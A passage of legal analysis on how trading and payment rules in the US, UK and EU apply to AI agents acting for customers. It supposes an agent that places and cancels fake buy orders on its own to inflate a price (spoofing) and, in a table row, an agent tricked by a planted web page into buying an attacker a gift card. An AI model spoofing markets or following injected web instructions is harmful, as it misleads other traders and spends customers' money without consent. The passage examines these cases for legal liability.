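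EU law also has detailed rules for algorithmic trading, and the UK kept very similar ones after leaving the bloc. The definition covers a computer program that decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. An agent that trades without approval seems to fit. Investment firms that trade this way have to:

- test their systems before using them;
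- set limits on order prices, values and volumes;
- be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once;
- tell their regulator that they trade algorithmically.

These duties apply to investment firms, and a private customer with an agent normally isn't one. A broker that runs agents for customers is much more likely to be covered, although it could argue that each customer is doing the trading. The US market access rule requires similar checks on orders, but it applies to the broker's connection to the market, whether a person or a program chose the trade.

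### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a customer owns 1,000 shares in a small company and tells an agent to sell them for as much as possible. The agent places several large buy orders just below the market price, which makes demand look strong. Other traders raise their bids, and the agent sells to them and then cancels its own buy orders. A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing, a form of market manipulation.

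Liability under US law often depends on what the trader intended. The main ban on manipulating share prices applies only to someone who meant to induce others to trade, and the SEC's general fraud rule requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. In this case the customer wanted a good price and knew nothing about the fake orders. The developer didn't know about the trade, and the model isn't a person a court can punish.

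With older software, prosecutors could look for intent in the design. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was convicted in 2015 of spoofing with a program that placed large orders and quickly canceled them. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. If an agent arrives at the same tactic by itself, there is no such request to use as evidence. Its logs might contain a plan to mislead other traders, but they wouldn't show that the customer intended to mislead anyone.

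A customer who ignores warnings is in a weaker position. If the broker sends an alert about canceled orders and the customer lets the agent continue, a court could find the customer reckless. The SEC can also bring some fraud charges that require only negligence.

Robinhood's agreement with its testers makes the user responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". That clause may determine whether Robinhood or the user pays for an investigation, but a prosecutor still has to prove intent.

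The UK and EU rules are easier to apply. Under their market abuse regulations, an order can be manipulation if it gives a false signal about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose a fine without proving intent. Criminal charges still generally require proof of intent. The regulator also has to decide whom to fine, which could be difficult if the customer, the platform and the broker each controlled part of the agent.

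FINRA faults firms that fail to look for suspicious patterns over several days or across different customers, and a firm can breach its supervision duties without intending any manipulation. A broker could therefore block an agent that repeatedly places and cancels large orders without first working out what anyone intended. By contrast, a price drop caused by many agents selling on the same news isn't manipulation in itself, because the orders reflect their owners' real wish to sell, even if the news is false.

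### When a payment counts as authorized

Liability for a card or bank payment depends on whether the customer authorized it. US lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, so how they apply to software is partly unsettled.

A customer who gives someone access to an account is generally responsible for that person's debit card payments and bank transfers, even if the person exceeds the customer's instructions. The customer remains responsible until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treat an agent the same way, a customer who sets a $30 limit only in the agent's instructions would have to pay for a $300 purchase. Federal law caps a customer's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply to use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority, and giving an agent a card number may create that authority.

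| What happens | Probable treatment under US card rules |
|---|---|
| The agent buys a flimsy dog toy instead of a durable one | Authorized; the customer can ask the shop for a refund |
| The agent orders a toy and the shop never sends it | Authorized, but the customer can dispute the charge |
| A fake shop gets the card number and a thief uses it later | Unauthorized |
| A planted web page tricks the agent into buying the attacker a gift card | Unsettled |

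In the last case, the customer gave the agent permission to shop, and the payment used a valid card number. But the customer never agreed to this purchase and got nothing from it.

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. Consent can cover a series of payments, so a customer could approve purchases up to a monthly limit in advance. Unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, the provider generally has to refund an unauthorized payment quickly, though the customer may have to bear a small amount.

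Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to many customers who were tricked into sending a bank transfer themselves. That rule assumes the fraudster deceived a person. If the fraudster deceived only the agent, the bank could argue that the rule doesn't apply, while the customer could argue that they never consented to the transfer.
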